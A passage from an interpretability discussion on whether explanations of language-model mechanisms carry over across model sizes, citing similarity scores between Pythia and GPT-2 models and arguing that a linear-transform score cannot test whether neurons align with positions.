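Some evidence suggests that explanations can carry over between models of different sizes. Sun and Toneva applied their score to language models completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. Pythia models matched each other across sizes, including one with 160 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion. GPT-2 models also matched each other. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that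 the two families use different circuits for the task.

Models of the same size can differ too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture on this task. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens), while each of the others needed only two.

Sun and Toneva's score, however, measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's hidden activations into another's. A rotation is a linear transformation, so the identity and rotated copying networks would match perfectly, although only the first has aligned neurons. The score therefore can't be used to test whether neurons are aligned with positions. To find out whether a null result about neurons holds at a larger size, a researcher has to repeat the neuron-level search on networks of that size, including some with planted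 alignment.
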